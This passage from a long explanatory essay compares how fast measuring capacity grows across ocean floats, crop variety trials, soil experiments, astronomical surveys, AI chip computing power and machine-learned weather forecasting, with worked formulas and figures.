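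The largest constraint is probably the need for funding every year. An array of 4,000 floats that each last five years needs about 800 replacements a year to stay the same size. The United States pays for half of Argo, but Dove and colleagues explain that this money comes from research programmes at several agencies rather than a permanent budget.

That support weakened in 2025 and 2026. Eos reports that NOAA's budget and cuts to federal research funding slowed American deployments, while the number of active European floats has fallen steadily since about 2020. *San Diego researchers are about to lose a way to track climate* (Kay and Murga, 2026) reported in August that federal funding for ocean-monitoring robots made at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography was about to end. *These Ocean Floats Offer Unique Early-Warning Capabilities. We Shouldn’t Let Them Go* (Bif and Jones, 2026) argued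 in November for keeping the BGC floats. The floats were then tracking how that year's El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, was changing the nutrients that fisheries depend on.

A separate American network, the Ocean Observatories Initiative, came closer to losing instruments already in the water. The National Science Foundation asked to cut the network's funding by 80% for 2026, and the Daily Herald reports that Congress refused. The foundation then announced that it would remove most of the network anyway. *Trump administration reverses course on plan to dismantle ocean monitoring network* (Vergano, 2026) reports that the foundation abandoned the plan in June, after scientists and lawmakers objected to removing some 900 buoys and sensors.

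Argo would shrink more gradually, because floats already at sea keep working until they fail. If every country stopped deploying them for a year, the array would lose about a fifth of its floats. In Cheng's experiment, losing a fifth of all ocean observations raised the error in the yearly heating rate by a third. Extra floats bought later could not measure how much the ocean had warmed during the gap.

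## Crop trials and the growing season

An ocean float can take a new profile every ten days, but a field of winter wheat gives one harvest a year. Plant breeders need several harvests to judge a new variety, because plants with different genes respond differently to soil and weather. An early-ripening wheat may escape a summer drought that ruins a late-ripening one, but yield less than it in a cool, wet year. Because of this *genotype-by-environment interaction*, results from one field in one year are a poor guide to how a variety will do elsewhere.

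Each site provides only one sample of weather per season, and neighbouring sites often have the same weather. *Genotype and environment interaction study* describes trials of spring wheat at five Swedish locations, where the average yield of fungicide-treated plots fell from 11.5 tonnes per hectare in 2017 to 6.95 in 2018. A bad year makes varieties harder to compare when it changes their ranking, but not when it lowers every variety's yield equally.

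Laidig, Piepho and colleagues (2016), in *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield*, analysed official German trials from 1983 to 2014. After they removed long-term trends, sites and seasons accounted for 76% of the variation in yield and the varieties themselves for 9%. The other 15% came from varieties responding differently to particular sites and seasons, and from random differences between plots. The analysis included only varieties that had passed the trials, so the genetic spread among all candidates was probably wider.

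### Testing a new variety

In a *multi-environment trial*, researchers grow the same varieties side by side at many sites, usually for several years. More than 100 new winter wheats enter Germany's official trials each year. Testers grow them for three years at up to 30 sites, with two or three plots of about 12 square metres per variety at each site. The authorities approve 15–20% of the varieties, and the federal states then usually test those for two more years before recommending them to farmers. Official testing takes three to six years depending on the country and crop, according to *A model-based approach to assist variety evaluation in sunflower crop* (2017).

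*Research and developmental strategies to hasten the improvement of orphan crops* gives the usual timetable for a new crop variety as eight to fourteen years, with three to seven for breeding, then about four for testing and one to three for release.

*A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* (Yan, 2021) describes how an oat programme in Ottawa selects its lines. Breeders plant about 10,000 lines in a nursery and pick 1,000 by eye. The next year they grow these in larger plots and keep about 200. Trials at several locations then take another four or five years. The eventual winners are usually clear by the fifth year of selection, and the remaining trials mainly confirm the result and provide data for registration. Some of the wait therefore comes from the rules, and regulators could shorten it without new technology if they accepted a higher risk of mistakes.

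### Can more sites replace more years?

Ronald Fisher, who became a statistician at the Rothamsted research station in England in 1919, worked out how sites and seasons contribute to a trial's error. Piepho (2026), in *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy*, gives a modern form of his result. If researchers compare varieties at m sites over n seasons, with p plots of each variety per site, then

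error variance = A/m + B/n + C/(mn) + D/(mnp)

The error variance here is half the variance of the estimated difference between two varieties. A measures how much the varieties' relative yields change from site to site, and B how much they change from season to season across all the sites. C measures changes specific to one site in one season, and D is the random variation between plots. Adding sites shrinks every term except B/n, which shrinks only when researchers add seasons.

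Yan judges a trial by its *heritability*, the share of the variation in varieties' average yields that comes from lasting genetic differences. With unlimited sites and plots, heritability over n seasons would be G/(G + B/n), where G is the genetic variance. For oat trials in Quebec from 2015 to 2017, Yan estimated G at 0.48 and B at 0.53. One season would therefore give a heritability of at most 0.48/(0.48 + 0.53), or about 0.48, however many fields the researchers planted, while three seasons would give at most 0.73.

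Yan aims for 0.75, which would take an average of 3.2 years in Quebec, although the estimate varied from 1.2 to 6.3 years depending on the period. Other breeders consider 0.5 enough for choosing the parents of the next cross, and a single season with many sites would nearly reach that. Recommending a variety to farmers requires more certainty.

Testing at more sites can partly replace testing over more years if the sites are far enough apart to have different weather. A breeder who wants to know how maize copes with heat can plant it somewhere hotter instead of waiting for a hot summer. *Optimal allocation of trials to sub-regions in crop variety testing* (Prus, Filová and colleagues, 2026) uses genetic data from INVITE, a European project that took this approach. Between 2021 and 2023, INVITE ran 36 maize experiments at 18 locations in eight countries, chosen to span a range of temperatures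 and evaporation. Some experiments were irrigated and others relied on rain.

Pooling trials across borders can help too. Piepho and Waqas Malik studied official maize trials in Germany and Poland, where the two countries mostly test different varieties. They found that analysing the results together greatly improved precision without any extra plots. Testing every variety in both countries would improve it further, even with the same total number of plots.

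The substitution works less well as sites become less alike. A hot site further south also has different soils, diseases and day lengths, so a variety may fail there for reasons unrelated to heat. Yan found that varieties' yields in two oat-growing zones of Quebec were moderately correlated, at 0.65, so trials in one zone helped breeders choose varieties for the other. Across eastern Canada, yields in the northern and southern zones were uncorrelated.

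Testing a crop at many nearby sites also can't show how it handles weather that none of them had during the trial. If a severe drought strikes a region one year in ten, a three-year trial has a 73% chance of missing it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Researchers can withhold water from some plots under shelters, but they have to guess which combination of heat, drought and disease an actual bad year would bring.

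### Gain per year

Breeders improve a crop by repeatedly choosing the best plants as parents. The *breeder's equation* gives the expected gain per year:

R = i × r × σ / L

The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen plants' average exceeds the average of all the candidates. Accuracy, r, is the correlation between the breeder's estimates and the plants' true genetic values. The genetic spread, σ, is the standard deviation of those true values, and L is the length of the breeding cycle in years.

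Suppose a breeder keeps the best 20% of candidates, which makes i about 1.4. If the accuracy is 0.8, the genetic spread is 0.4 tonnes per hectare and a cycle takes eight years, the gain is 1.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 8, or 0.056 tonnes per hectare a year. The inputs are invented, but the result is close to the gain that Laidig and colleagues attribute to breeding in German winter wheat.

Halving the cycle to four years doubles the gain to 0.112 tonnes if accuracy stays at 0.8. If the breeder saves those four years by skipping field trials and accuracy falls to 0.4, the gain returns to 0.056. At an accuracy of 0.3, it is 0.042, which is less than the original programme's gain.

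### Six generations a year

After crossing two varieties of a self-pollinating crop such as wheat, breeders grow several generations until the plants breed true. Each generation halves the share of genes for which a plant carries two different versions. *Speed breeding* shortens this stage by keeping plants at a controlled temperature under about 22 hours of light a day, so that they flower early, and by harvesting the seed before it would normally ripen. Scientists at the University of Queensland developed the method, drawing on NASA's work on growing wheat in space, according to *Next-Generation Breeding Strategies for Climate-Ready Crops*.

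*Faster, Smarter, Precise* reports four to seven generations a year for cereals and legumes that flower in long days. Breeders get one in the field, or two to three if they use a winter nursery. Soybeans normally need short days to flower, but *Rapid generation advancement in soybean* describes a method that applies 22-hour days only after flowering and reportedly produces six generations a year.

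In *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs*, speed breeding fits the first four years of an eight-year cycle into one, shortening the cycle to five years. If nothing else changes, the yearly genetic gain rises by a factor of 8/5, or 1.6.

If a crop variety needs five years of breeding, four of testing and two for release, it takes eleven years to reach farmers. Using speed breeding to cut the first stage to one year reduces the total to seven, four of them spent on field testing. Speed breeding cannot shorten those trials, because a plant grown in a small pot under 22 hours of light a day is a poor guide to yield in a farmer's field. Breeders who use it therefore need another way to choose among plants, and *Integrating genomics and genome editing for orphan crop improvement* recommends combining it with selection by DNA.

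### Predicting yield from DNA

In *genomic prediction*, researchers estimate how a plant would yield without growing it in a field. They start with plants that have already been through trials and read thousands of DNA markers, places where the genetic code commonly varies. A simple model then estimates how much each marker adds or subtracts:

predicted yield = average + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x records which versions of a marker the plant carries, and each b is that marker's estimated effect. Breeders can apply the formula to a seedling and choose parents within weeks. But crossing reshuffles the DNA and can separate a marker from the gene whose effect it tracked, so breeders need new field trials from time to time to keep the model accurate. Weather also affects accuracy. *The accuracy of prediction of genomic selection in elite hybrid rye populations* found lower accuracy when the model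 predicted yields for a location or year missing from its training data.

Genomic data can also make trials cheaper. In *sparse testing*, breeders grow each variety at only some of the sites and use results from its relatives to estimate how it would do at the others. If 1,000 varieties each go to two of five sites, the trial needs 2,000 plots instead of 5,000.

Genomes to Fields, an American maize research network, has run competitions to test how well models predict yield in a new season. *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. Teams trained their models on 4,683 hybrids grown between 2014 and 2021 in 217 environments, each a single site in a single year. They then predicted the yields of 548 hybrids in 26 environments in 2022. Only 8% of these hybrids had been in earlier trials. The sites were familiar, though,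 and the teams had the weather records for 2022, which a breeder choosing seed for next year would not have.

The winning team's typical error was 2.33 tonnes per hectare, about 23% of the average yield. The second-placed team did not use the genetic data, but its error was only slightly larger, at 2.35. This was possible because environments differed much more than hybrids did, and the scoring rewarded teams that estimated each environment's average well. Even so, nearly every team's forecast was too low for the highest-yielding environment, in Wisconsin.

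A breeder cares more about which hybrids will do best at a given site. Within an environment, the correlation between the winner's predictions and the measured yields averaged 0.357, so the predictions accounted for about 13% of the variation between hybrids (0.357² ≈ 0.13). The measured yields were noisy, so the correlation with the hybrids' true performance was probably higher. If half of the measured variation were noise, that correlation would be about 0.5 (0.357/√0.5).

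Neural networks had no clear advantage in that competition, but newer ones have done better. *MixINN* (Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis, 2026) first used a statistical model to separate the effects of hybrid, environment and their interaction from noise, then trained networks to predict these effects from 20,000 DNA markers and 33 measures of weather, soil and farm management. On the 2022 data, it ranked hybrids better than the methods breeders currently use. Selecting the top 20% by its predictions raised average yield by 5.8%, or by 7.2% when selecting for specific growing environments.

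That gain is useful, but it comes from a single test season. Potze and colleagues had only eight training years, and these differed so much that tuning a model depended heavily on which year they held back to check it. *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition* (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger training set of about 180,000 plots, 5,205 hybrids and 272 environments. These data still cover only ten seasons, and the network can add just one more each year, even if it adds thousands of plots.

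### Measuring plots from the air

Drones and other sensors let researchers measure growing plants repeatedly, without walking every row or waiting for harvest. Healthy leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, so a common measure of greenness is

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Thermal cameras also measure leaf temperature, which rises when a plant is short of water and evaporates less. Satellites can make similar measurements of whole fields, but a 12-square-metre plot covers only about one pixel in an image from Planet's Dove satellites.

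In 2016, Jessica Rutkoski and colleagues tested whether aerial measurements of greenness and canopy temperature could help predict the yields of wheat lines they had not yet harvested. In trials of 557 lines in five environments, adding the measurements raised the accuracy of genomic prediction within an environment by an average of 70%. The improvement was much smaller once they corrected for when each line produced its ears, so a large part of what the sensors had detected was whether a plant was early or late.

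Sensors can therefore raise r in the breeder's equation, and may let breeders discard poor lines weeks before harvest. They record in more detail how plants respond to this year's weather, but breeders still have to wait until next year to see how plants respond to next year's weather. Breeders increasingly want to use satellite and drone data on growing conditions when choosing varieties, and Piepho notes that nobody has yet explored how this should affect trial design.

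### Questions that take decades

Some farming practices change the soil so slowly that ten seasons are too few to measure the effect. In 1843, researchers at Rothamsted began growing winter wheat with different fertilisers on a field called Broadbalk. The trial is now the world's oldest continuously running agricultural experiment, according to *Impacts of G x E x M on Nitrogen Use Efficiency*. In 1882 they stopped farming one section, which has since become woodland.

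*Edaphic factors and plants influence denitrification in soils* reports soil carbon of 6.23% under the trees, 3.21% on a plot manured every year and 0.93% on one given neither manure nor nitrogen fertiliser. Nitrogen fertiliser raises soil carbon less than manure does, and it does so mainly because better-fed wheat leaves more roots and stubble behind. *Is it possible to attain the same soil organic matter content* reports 38 tonnes of carbon per hectare in the topsoil of a fertilised plot and 31 in an unfertilised one.

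If that difference of seven tonnes built up over about 160 years, the average change was 0.04 tonnes a year, or roughly a thousandth of the carbon in the soil. Carbon also varies from one spot to the next, which makes small changes hard to detect. If researchers could reliably detect a difference of two tonnes, they would need about 45 years at that average rate, though the change was probably faster at first. Taking four times as many soil samples would halve the sampling error and the wait, but it would not show when the carbon would stop rising.

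Broadbalk's age is also a disadvantage. The experiment began long before Fisher showed why researchers should repeat each treatment on several plots in random order, and *Consolidating soil carbon turnover models by improved estimates of belowground carbon input* notes that it has no true randomised replication. Later researchers divided the plots into sections, but samples from one plot still share whatever was unusual about its soil. The wheat varieties have also changed, so the yield record mixes the effects of breeding, weather and fertiliser.

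Here too, researchers can sometimes use more plots instead of waiting more years. At Woburn, Rothamsted's sister site, plots that had received manure, sewage sludge or compost contained different amounts of carbon when those treatments stopped. Researchers then sampled them for between five and twelve years. If carbon always declines along the same curve, a plot with less carbon is further along it. *The importance of long‐term experiments in agriculture* describes how the researchers shifted each plot's measurements in time until they joined into one exponential curve, which covered a much longer period than any single plot's record.

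The method assumes that carbon from sludge and carbon from manure decay in the same way, which the researchers could partly check by seeing whether the pieces overlapped. It also assumes that the decay rate stays the same from one decade to the next. But soil microbes generally work faster in warmer soil, and *Major limitations to achieving “4 per 1000” increases in soil organic carbon* reports that Rothamsted and Woburn warmed by about 1 °C in 25 to 30 years. A curve pieced together from short records cannot show how decades of warming would change the decline.

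## How fast measuring capacity has grown

Astronomers now measure thousands of times as many galaxies a year as they did in the late 1970s, while wheat researchers still get one harvest a year. Measuring capacity has grown quickly where better electronics were enough to increase it, and slowly where that took bigger mirrors or more instruments at sea.

### Doubling times

Doubling times make it possible to compare quantities with different units. If a quantity grows steadily from N₁ to N₂ in t years, its doubling time is

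T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

Astronomers use a galaxy's *redshift*, the amount by which the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, to work out how far away it is. In 1978 they had redshifts for no more than about 2,000 galaxies, according to da Costa's *Galaxy Redshift Surveys*. In April 2026 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona completed its planned map of more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, which are distant, very bright objects with black holes at their centres (AURA, *DESI completes planned 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*, 2026). That is about 23,500 times as many in 48 years, so the number doubled about every 3.3 years on average.

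| Quantity | Start | End | Doubling time | Ten years' growth at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the largest optical telescope mirror | 4.9 m² (1917) | 85 m² (2026) | 26.5 years | 1.3 times |
| Pixels in the largest astronomical camera | 10,000 (1974) | 3.2 billion (2025) | 2.8 years | 12 times |
| Galaxies and quasars with redshifts | 2,000 (1978) | 47 million (2026) | 3.3 years | 8 times |
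| Confirmed planets around other stars | 90 (2002) | 6,061 (2025) | 3.8 years | 6 times |
| Argo floats at sea | 3,000 (2007) | 4,000 (2026) | about 46 years | 1.2 times |

The areas are those of full circles, 2.5 metres wide for the Mount Wilson telescope in California and 10.4 metres wide for the Gran Telescopio Canarias, which *Largest Telescopes through Time* lists as the record holder since 2009. The planet counts come from Koberlein's *Over 5000* and the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *2025 Exoplanet Archive News* (2025).

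The galaxy and planet counts are running totals, so they would rise even if astronomers added the same number every year. But the number of galaxies added each year has grown about as fast as the total. According to Davis and Newman's *Mining the Sky with Redshift Surveys*, the first large survey, which began in 1978, added about 2,000 redshifts in two years. DESI averaged more than nine million a year, so the yearly rate has doubled every 3.4 years on average.

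### Slow mirrors and fast electronics

Racine (2003), in *The Historical Growth of Telescope Aperture*, compiled the sizes of 177 telescopes and found that their width had doubled about every 50 years since Galileo, so their area had doubled about every 25 years. Telescope makers moved from lenses to mirrors and from metal to glass, but the pace hardly changed. Racine suggests this may be because every design depended on making a very precise surface and keeping it in shape over an ever greater width.

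The total area of all large telescopes has grown faster than the record for a single telescope, because more countries now build them. Racine counts eight telescopes about four metres wide commissioned between 1966 and 1982, and 19 of six to ten metres between 1992 and 2007. If the later telescopes were typically eight metres wide, that group had nine or ten times the total collecting area of the earlier one.

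The 39-metre Extremely Large Telescope will be far ahead of the historical trend. Racine's curve for the largest working telescopes puts the record at about 15 metres in 2029, when the new telescope is due to open, and at 39 metres only in the 2090s. This size is possible because builders can now make a mirror from hundreds of computer-aligned segments instead of a single surface. But the telescope may not start a faster trend. Scientific American's *Astronomy Is Facing an End of the Era of Monster Telescopes* argues that cost and engineering may make it one of the largest ground-based telescopes that will ever be built. The telescope's planners originally considered a width of 100 metres.

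Cameras improved much faster. The first astronomical picture from a CCD, the light-sensitive chip that replaced photographic plates, was a 100 × 100 pixel image of the Moon, taken in 1974 (Vlasyuk, Afanasieva and colleagues, 2024, *Large-format imaging systems based on solid-state detectors in optical astronomy*). By 2000 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had a camera with 30 chips and about 126 million pixels, so pixel counts had doubled every 1.9 years on average. From Sloan's camera to Rubin's, which has 3.2 billion pixels, they doubled every 5.4 years. A chip can't be larger than the silicon wafer it comes from, so astronomers now make bigger cameras mainly by fitting more chips side by side.

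Some improvements in detectors can happen only once. In early CCDs, electrodes covered part of the surface, and the chips recorded at most about half of the light. Manufacturers later thinned the chips and turned them over so that light entered from the back, and some now record more than 90% at certain wavelengths. Van den Bergh pointed out in *The Future of Extragalactic Research* (1999) that little more could be gained here, since no detector can record more than 100% of the light that reaches it.

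Electronic noise has also fallen about as far as it usefully can. In the late 1970s, reading out a pixel added an error of 40 to 50 electrons, while good modern chips add about three. Suppose a pixel detects 100 photons, a count that varies randomly by about √100, or 10. With a readout error of 45 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100/√(100 + 45²), or 2.2. With an error of three it is 9.6, and with no readout error it would be 10.

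For galaxy distances, the largest gain came from observing many objects at once. The survey that began in 1978 used a 1.5-metre telescope and recorded 20 to 30 galaxies on a clear night, one after another. DESI uses a four-metre telescope that opened in 1973. DESI's 5,000 robotic optical fibres each collect light from a different object and move to new targets roughly every 20 minutes (ICCUB's *DESI completes planned 3D map of the universe and continues exploring*). The yearly number of redshifts rose about 9,400-fold between the two surveys. The wider mirror accounts for a factor of seven, which leaves a factor of about 1,300 for the fibres, better detectors and more efficient observing.

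Imaging surveys have depended more on mirrors. Tyson (2010), in *Optical Synoptic Telescopes*, expected Rubin to scan the sky 100 times faster than the surveys of 2000. Rubin's mirror has about 11 times the area of Sloan's, so a further factor of at least nine has to come from other improvements, mainly the camera's wider view.

Good management can add capacity too. DESI's team planned to record 34 million galaxies and quasars in five years and recorded 38% more. ICCUB credits people across the project, from software to telescope operations, who each found savings of one to three per cent in their area. The original plan may also have been cautious.

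### Jumps and plateaus

A long-run doubling time can hide a jump followed by much slower growth. By 2012, astronomers knew of nearly 800 planets around other stars. They had found most of the early ones by detecting the slight wobble a planet causes in its star, which usually meant studying stars one at a time. NASA's Kepler telescope, launched in 2009, watched more than 150,000 stars at once for the slight dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front. In May 2016, researchers announced 1,284 new planets together, more than doubling Kepler's total (Science News' *Kepler telescope doubles its count of known exoplanets*).

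That October, Mamajek (2016), in *Cumulative Number of Exoplanets Discoveries Versus Time*, fitted a curve to the discoveries and found a doubling time of 27.3 months. He extended the curve to a million planets by about 2034, which he called a "wild extrapolation". His formula gives about 79,000 planets for December 2025, 13 times the actual number. The count reached 5,000 in March 2022, according to Live Science's *It's official*, and at the pace since then it would take more than 13 years to double. Part of the shortfall comes from planets awaiting confirmation, which often requires further observations from other telescopes. NASA lists over 8,000 unconfirmed candidates.

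Argo's array of floats also grew quickly at first, but it has expanded by only about a third since 2007. Most new floats now replace failed ones. To double the array, countries would have to double their deployments permanently or make floats that last twice as long. In a telescope survey, by contrast, the galaxies recorded each year stay in the catalogue after the instrument stops working.

### Why bytes are a poor measure

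DESI sends about 80 gigabytes of data a night to its computing centre. Tyson gives Rubin's planned output as 30 terabytes a night, about 375 times as much. DESI splits each galaxy's light into its colours to measure its redshift precisely, which takes relatively few bytes. Rubin photographs far more galaxies, but astronomers can only estimate their distances roughly from their overall colours, so they will not learn 375 times as much from it about the expansion of the universe. DESI's first three years of data have already produced hints that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, may be changing over time.

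Repeated observations also add less information than their volume suggests. Rubin plans to photograph each part of its main survey area about 1,000 times in ten years. For an unchanging galaxy, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of pictures, so ten years of pictures take up ten times as much storage as one year's but improve the ratio by a factor of only 3.2. The thousandth picture improves it by 0.05%, although it might still record an exploding star.

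Correlated data add less still. Suppose n instruments measure the same quantity equally well, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand instruments are worth 9.9 independent ones, and a million are worth just under 10. The second network would produce a thousand times as many bytes and almost no extra information about that quantity. It might still reveal local differences between the instruments' sites.

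Pixel counts have a similar weakness. A camera with pixels half as wide needs four times as many to cover the same area of sky. But if the atmosphere already blurs every star across several of the larger pixels, the smaller ones add hardly any detail.

Tyson avoids some of these problems by counting how many galaxies a survey can measure each year to a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. By this measure, surveys improved exponentially while the total light-collecting area of telescopes stayed "comparatively constant". Even a good count is an imperfect guide to how much has been learned. The number of galaxies with redshifts grew about a hundredfold between 1978 and 1998, yet da Costa wrote at the end of that period that many 25-year-old questions still had no convincing answer. Some of the biggest surprises had come from small surveys. In 1986 a map of one thin slice of sky showed that galaxies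 lie along sharp boundaries around enormous empty regions. A survey completed about ten years later covered a far larger volume and found broadly the same pattern.

### When capacity shrinks

Instruments also wear out, and they aren't always replaced. The 305-metre Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico collapsed in December 2020 after two of its support cables failed, and the US National Science Foundation decided not to rebuild it. China has a larger dish, but that dish lacks a radar transmitter like the one Arecibo used to track asteroids.

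Ageing satellites can leave gaps in long records. The two GRACE satellites, launched in 2002, measured small changes in the Earth's gravity, from which researchers calculated how much ice Greenland was losing and how much groundwater farmers were pumping. NASA and its German partners designed them to last five years, but they lasted 15. Their batteries failed in 2017, and the replacements didn't launch until May 2018, which left a gap of about 11 months in the record. Researchers can estimate the overall change across the gap, but they can't recover every month's changes within it.

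Sometimes the technology works, but there aren't enough ships, staff or money to maintain or deploy it. In 2012 NOAA retired the ship that maintained the moored buoys it uses to monitor El Niño in the tropical Pacific. By early 2014 the buoys were returning only about 40% of the data they should have. NOAA then paid for more ship time and restored most of the network. In 2025 staff shortages led the US National Weather Service to reduce or suspend balloon launches at around a tenth of its sites. Budget cuts also slowed American float deployments that year.

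### Set beside AI computing power

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total computing power available has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

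At the slower of these rates, doubling every nine months, the computing power sold each quarter would grow by a factor of about 10,000 in ten years (2^13.3). Over the same period, at the rates in the table, astronomers would have about eight times as many galaxy redshifts, and the largest mirror would have 1.3 times the area. If astronomers' own computing power grew as fast as AI chip sales, they would have over 1,000 times as much for each galaxy. Analyses that need too much computing power today could become routine, and a larger share of the remaining questions would be limited by instruments.

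The factor of 10,000 is based on less than three years of data, and the planet counts show how misleading a short trend can be. Growth in chip sales has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

Chip sales have grown both because chips have improved and because companies are spending more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for six Extremely Large Telescopes at the baseline cost of about $1.5 billion each that Scientific American gives. Mirrors have therefore grown slowly partly because so little money goes into them, although more money would not make a large mirror cool any faster.

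The two growth rates also don't show how fast knowledge will grow. Ten thousand times the computing power need not produce ten thousand times the discoveries, and one new kind of telescope could reveal something that more data from the old ones never would. Faster computing could add measuring capacity directly, as it does for the Argus Array. Cantalloube and Noûs expect the Square Kilometre Array to spend some of its time not observing, because it can't save everything it measures.

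## Weather forecasts learned from past observations

Weather forecasters have already used extra computing power to improve their forecasts. In the past few years, neural networks trained on historical weather data have overtaken the best physics-based models on many measures, using observations from existing satellites, balloons and weather stations.

### From observations to a forecast

A forecast starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Observations alone can't provide one, because weather balloons rise from several hundred sites, usually twice a day, and leave most of the ocean unmeasured. Many satellites record radiation rather than temperature or wind. Forecasters fill the gaps with *data assimilation*, which combines new observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier. That forecast carries information from older observations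 into places that have no new ones.

For a single temperature, the calculation is

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = σf² / (σf² + σo²)

Here σf and σo are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Suppose the forecast is 10 °C with σf = 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with σo = 0.5 °C. Then K is 0.8 and the analysis is 11.6 °C. Its typical error is about 0.45 °C, smaller than that of the forecast or the thermometer.

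The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, does this for the whole globe. In simplified form, it searches for the starting state that makes this sum as small as possible:

(start − earlier forecast)² / σf² + Σ (observation − model value)² / σo²

The Σ sums over the observations from a 12-hour window, more than 20 million of them according to *GraphDOP* (2024). For a satellite observation, the software calculates the radiation the instrument would have recorded if the model's atmosphere were real. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), then steps the analysis forward in time using equations for the movement of air and heat.

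### ERA5, the training set

ECMWF also runs data assimilation on old observations to produce ERA5, a reanalysis that estimates the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. It used one version of its software throughout, so that a software upgrade would not look like a change in the weather. The observations still changed over time, and many AI models learn only from the years since 1979, which have worldwide satellite measurements of the atmosphere. The 44 years from 1979 through 2022 contain about 64,000 snapshots at six-hour intervals.

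ERA5 is convenient for machine learning because it covers a regular grid with no gaps. Nearly all AI weather models have trained on it at least in part, according to Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) in *MAUSAM*. The IFS filled in the values that nobody had measured, so these models have learned from the IFS as well as from instruments.

AI models trained on ERA5 may also have learned its errors. Gupta and colleagues compared seven AI models with 458 Indian weather stations and found errors 15–45% larger than when they used ERA5 as the reference. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a station measures one spot and a grid value describes an area many kilometres across. But scoring a model against its own training data also hides any errors that the two share.

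ERA5 comes out too late to start a real-time forecast. The preliminary version appears about five days after the date it covers, and the final one after two to three months (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026, *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*). A model trained on ERA5 therefore has to start real-time forecasts from some other analysis. ECMWF began producing ERA5's successor, ERA6, in March 2026 (Sleigh, 2026, *Model cycle updates*).

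### How AIFS learns

ECMWF's own neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has produced operational forecasts alongside the IFS since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.1. The network takes two analyses, one current and one six hours old, and predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Running it forty times, with its predictions fed back in as input, gives a ten-day forecast.

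AIFS first learned to forecast single six-hour steps from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. It then trained on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2022, which resemble the analyses its daily forecasts start from. During this stage, the team gradually lengthened the forecasts from one step to twelve to teach the network to limit the errors that build up when it works from its own predictions. Training took about three days in total on a supercomputer. A ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

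The network has no laws of physics built in, and an earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that sets negative amounts to zero, which also improved the rain forecasts.

### Withholding observations

In an *observing system experiment*, researchers withhold one kind of observation and measure how much forecasts worsen. In August 2026, Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of observing system experiments*, reported such an experiment on both ECMWF models. They used two three-month periods, June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023. For each period they produced one set of analyses with all the observations and four more, each without one of these types:

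- conventional observations, from weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft
- microwave radiation measured by satellites
- infrared radiation measured by satellites
- radio occultation, which measures how the air bends navigation signals.

The IFS produced all the analyses, and the team then ran ten-day forecasts from each set with both models. Because AIFS and the IFS had identical starting points, any difference between them arose during the forecast. To save computing time, the team ran the IFS on a grid of about 27 kilometres instead of its usual nine, which may have favoured AIFS slightly.

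With all the observations, AIFS's errors were mostly 10–25% smaller than the IFS's in the middle and upper troposphere (the troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where most weather occurs). At day five, this gave AIFS about half a day of extra skill in the northern extratropics, one day in the southern extratropics and a day and a half in the tropics. Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated in 2015 that forecasts had been gaining about one day of skill per decade, so AIFS's lead equals roughly five to fifteen years of progress at that rate.

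Some of that lead may come from an overlap between training and testing. AIFS 1.1 was trained on data up to the end of 2022, which includes four of the six test months. Its advantage over the IFS was typically twice as large in June to August 2022 as in the following winter. The training data covered all of that summer but only December of the winter. Bormann and colleagues suggest that AIFS may simply have reduced model error more in that summer season. Repeating the test on later months would help separate these explanations. The overlap probably doesn't account for the whole lead, since AIFS was ahead in winter too.

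AIFS also does worse than the IFS on some measures. Its errors were mostly larger in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) used weather station readings to evaluate both systems' ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. Before statistical correction, the AIFS ensemble scored 4.6% worse than the IFS ensemble one day ahead and 3.7% worse ten days ahead. After correction, the difference was not significant at more than 70% of stations.

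When Bormann and colleagues withheld observations, both AIFS and the IFS became less accurate. Losing conventional observations reduced accuracy most in the northern extratropics, where they are most plentiful, while losing microwave data reduced it most in the southern extratropics, which are mostly ocean. The percentage increase in error was usually larger in AIFS. In five-day forecasts of high-altitude tropical winds, withholding conventional, microwave or infrared data caused at least twice as large an increase in AIFS as in the IFS.

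Radio occultation was the exception. Withholding it affected both models similarly in the troposphere, but in the stratosphere it affected AIFS much less than it affected the other model. That version of AIFS represents the stratosphere poorly, and its training gave little weight to those heights.

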